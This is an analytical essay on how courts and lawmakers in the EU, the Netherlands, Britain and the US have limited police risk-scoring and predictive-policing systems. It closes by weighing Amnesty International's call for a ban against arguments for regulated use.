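The EU's highest court limited one kind of suspicion score before the AI Act existed. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, had challenged the law under which governments screen airline passengers' booking records. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) upheld the EU directive behind that law, but only if it is read narrowly.

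Agencies may compare passengers with databases of wanted people or with criteria fixed in advance. They may not use machine learning that can change the criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. The criteria must target people whom officials might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime, include evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and not discriminate directly or indirectly.

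This rules out a feedback loop that runs without human checks, but an official could still study biased arrest records and approve the same change the software would have made. The ruling also leaves some room for a model that learns from past cases once and then stays fixed, provided it is simple enough to meet the court's other requirements.

One of those demands is that people be able to understand how the criteria and the program work, so that they can decide whether to go to court. If they sue, the judge must be able to examine the criteria and all the evidence behind the decision. The person concerned must be able to do the same, unless state security is at risk. A vendor that could not explain a score, or an agency that refused to, would have trouble meeting this standard.

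The court also required officials to review every match individually and without automation. It noted that the screening had produced a fairly substantial number of false positives in 2018 and 2019, and said the system's suitability depended essentially on this review. Governments must give reviewers objective criteria for deciding whether a match really concerns a possible offender and whether the automated process discriminates, which is stricter than only requiring a person to check the score before a search.

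The Court of Justice of the European Union also limited how governments may use the data and whose records they may hold, in addition to considering how accurately the system assessed each person. Governments may use the data against terrorism and serious crime linked to air travel, but not against ordinary crime or illegal immigration. They may not screen every flight within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat, and after six months they must delete the records of passengers who show no sign of risk.

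The ruling applies directly only to passenger screening. The Commission says the ruling may also help courts interpret "human assessment" in the AI Act, so the ruling's requirements could eventually affect police scores based on other data.

### Ethnicity in Dutch border checks

A Dutch ruling deals with ethnicity, a factor that the word "solely" might otherwise allow. In 2018 border police selected Mpanzu Bamenga, an Eindhoven city councillor, for a check at the city's airport. He and several organisations, including Amnesty's Dutch branch, sued the state over the use of ethnicity in these checks on travellers from other countries in Europe's passport-free area. In 2021 a district court allowed the border police to consider ethnicity alongside other indicators.

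The Court of Appeal in The Hague reversed that decision in February 2023. It barred the border police from using race or ethnicity in the risk profiles for these checks or in choosing whom to stop, even as one factor among several. The court found that the state had not justified treating people differently on that basis.

The US court in *Brignoni-Ponce* objected to relying on ethnic appearance alone, while the Dutch court objected to giving it any part in the selection. Under the Dutch approach, using an ethnic feature in a score would be unlawful even if the score also used 20 legitimate features.

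Discrimination law is less effective against proxies for ethnicity, such as travel routes, names or places of residence, than against the use of ethnicity itself. A person who challenged a proxy would usually have to show that it puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage, which requires figures that police might not collect or publish.

### Britain's duty to check for bias

Britain has no equivalent of Article 5(1)(d), but its public bodies must consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal applied this duty to police software in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police*. Ed Bridges had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

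The court found that South Wales Police had never properly tried to establish whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had withheld details of its training data as commercially confidential. The judges said this might be understandable but did not relieve the force of its own duty to check for bias. They also said that having an officer review each match before anyone acted on it was not enough to meet that duty.

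The force broke the law by failing to make reasonable enquiries into whether the software was biased, so Bridges did not have to prove that it was. This makes the ruling especially useful for challenging secret scores, because a person who cannot see a model's data can still ask whether the police tested it. The court also found that the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

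The equality duty applies to any software a police force buys, whether it identifies people, as facial recognition does, or predicts crime. The duty's weakness is that it governs only the process. A force that tested a score, found a disparity and considered it carefully might still be able to use the score if it could justify the disparity under discrimination law.

In January 2026 the British government announced Police.AI, a national centre to test AI tools for policing and help forces adopt them. It also promised a public register of the AI that forces use. Central testing could keep the 43 forces in England and Wales from relying on vendors' assurances. But because Police.AI is meant to promote AI in policing, it is poorly placed to be the only body scrutinising these tools. The register would not tell people when a score had led police to stop them.

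British regulators have used existing law against a scoring system at least once, in the data protection case over London's Gangs Matrix. That case is better evidence of enforcement than anything yet announced under the EU's ban, although regulators acted only after police had used the matrix for years.

### City bans and federal rules in the United States

In June 2020 Santa Cruz, California, an early user of PredPol, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. The city council can still approve a tool if peer-reviewed research shows that it will protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias. This puts the burden of proof on the police before they use a tool, whereas an ordinary audit begins after they have started using it.

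New Orleans banned predictive policing and facial recognition later the same year. In July 2022, as violent crime rose, the city council again allowed police to use facial recognition to investigate violent offences. A local ban can therefore be easier to undo than a court ruling based on constitutional rights.

City bans also apply only to a city's own agencies, so Santa Cruz can control what its police buy, but not what a county sheriff, the state police or the Border Patrol does. A city officer might also receive a tip from a federal agent without learning that software produced it. Unless an ordinance covers information from other agencies, officers could act on a prediction that their own department is barred from making.

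An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies treats AI used to assess individuals' risk for law enforcement as high-impact by default. It gave agencies a year to test such systems, assess their effects, arrange human oversight and offer people a way to appeal, or stop using them.

The memorandum allows an agency to waive these requirements if they would seriously impede critical operations, and it exempts national security systems. It also dropped a separate 2024 instruction to look for and reduce algorithmic discrimination, although impact assessments must still consider civil rights. It does not cover state or local police. When a federal score contributes to a local officer's decision to stop a driver for a broken light, the driver can hardly use a federal appeal process without knowing about the score.

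### What each kind of rule would stop

Lawmakers have four main options, which they can combine: require agencies to publish and audit their scores, limit the scores' data or purpose, require facts independent of the score before a stop, or ban the scores. The table applies each option to three uses of a score described earlier. The last row uses the ban that Amnesty International proposes.

| Rule | Flagging drivers whom nobody suspects | Cancelling officers' weakest stops | Offering help to likely shooting victims |
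|---|---|---|---|
| Publication and audit | Continues, with known error rates | Continues | Continues |
| Limits on data or purpose | Continues with permitted data and for permitted crimes | Continues with permitted data | Continues if police cannot use the list |
| Independent facts before a stop | A flag alone can no longer lead to a stop | Continues | Continues |
| Full ban on predicting offenders | Ends | Ends | Continues, because the score does not predict offending |

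Publication would have helped most where agencies did not know how their systems worked. In Chicago, it could have revealed much earlier that scores were outdated and that officers were mistaken about who had one. But it would not stop an agency from accepting a poor hit rate, and it would do little for people whom police wrongly search before the figures appear.

Limits on the data a score may use work best against an explicit ethnic criterion, as in the Dutch case. Limits on a score's purpose can prevent an agency from using a system built against terrorism for petty crime. However, restricting a score to serious crimes can increase the share of its flags that are wrong, because serious crimes are usually rarer than minor ones. There will still be many such errors, though they may be easier to justify when the danger is great.

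Requiring independent facts directly addresses the base-rate problem. Suppose the imagined system flags a driver, who then has a 0.9% chance of carrying contraband. A witness also describes something 50 times as common among carriers as among innocent drivers. If that evidence is independent of the score, the chance rises to about 31%. If the officer instead notices that the car is a rental, which the program has already counted, the chance remains 0.9%.

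The rule would also need to cover pretext stops. Otherwise, an officer could cite a crossed lane line instead of producing the independent facts. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the rule when one agency asks another to stop a car, and by requiring police to disclose the request in court. Without those additions, the officers who stopped Schott could have technically complied with the rule.

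Requiring supporting facts for a stop does not correct bias in whom officers investigate. If software flags twice as many innocent members of one group as of another, officers will investigate twice as many innocent people in that group, even if they stop only those for whom they find supporting facts. Audits by group would still be needed to detect this.

### A ban or regulated use

Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders*, published in June 2026, calls for a ban on these systems in policing, migration and social security "even when humans make the final decisions". The proposed ban covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning, so it would apply to a points list, which the AI Act might not cover. Until legislatures pass the ban, Amnesty International wants authorities to stop using the systems and to halt their development, production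 and sale.

Amnesty International argues that risk profiling breaches international human rights law. Reducing crime is a legitimate aim, but governments must show that a measure which treats groups differently is necessary and proportionate. Amnesty finds very little published evidence that these systems work. It also argues that a prediction turns a hypothetical suspect into an actual one, which threatens the presumption of innocence, and that secrecy leaves people unable to defend themselves.

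Evaluators found no clear benefit from the lists in Chicago and Los Angeles, and the Border Patrol has published no hit rate. An agency that cannot show any benefit has a weak argument that wrongly stopping people is necessary.

New York's records were good enough to identify many of the stops least likely to find a weapon, so Amnesty goes too far in claiming that data good enough to predict crime "does not and will never exist". A ban on all risk assessment would prevent police from using a score based on such records to cancel those stops. Amnesty's claim is much stronger for general predictions of who will become an offender, because police have no measure of offending that doesn't depend on where and whom they police.

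Barrett argues for regulating predictive algorithms rather than banning them. A categorical ban, in Barrett's view, would prevent the technology from improving, and well-designed predictions might reduce discrimination and make policing more efficient. Barrett does not trust courts to supply the safeguards, especially at the border, where constitutional protection is weakest, and therefore calls for a statute that carefully limits the algorithms and encourages better ones.

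This argument depends on a statute being in place when police start using the software. The Border Patrol expanded its travel-pattern programme under internal policies and largely in secret. In Europe, the main duties on high-risk police systems have been delayed until the end of 2027, and until 2030 for many older systems. Someone who supports regulated use in principle can reasonably oppose a particular score that is not yet regulated.

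A temporary ban on using scores to choose whom to stop would address that gap without settling the larger dispute. Agencies could still test a model on past records or run it alongside officers' decisions without showing them the scores, and services could still use predictions to find people in danger. Police would have to show what the score added before searching anyone because of it, much as Santa Cruz requires. Amnesty would object that the ban still treats risk profiling as potentially acceptable and lets its development continue. Supporters of the technology would object that tests hidden from officers cannot show what flagged people were carrying when officers had no reason to stop them.
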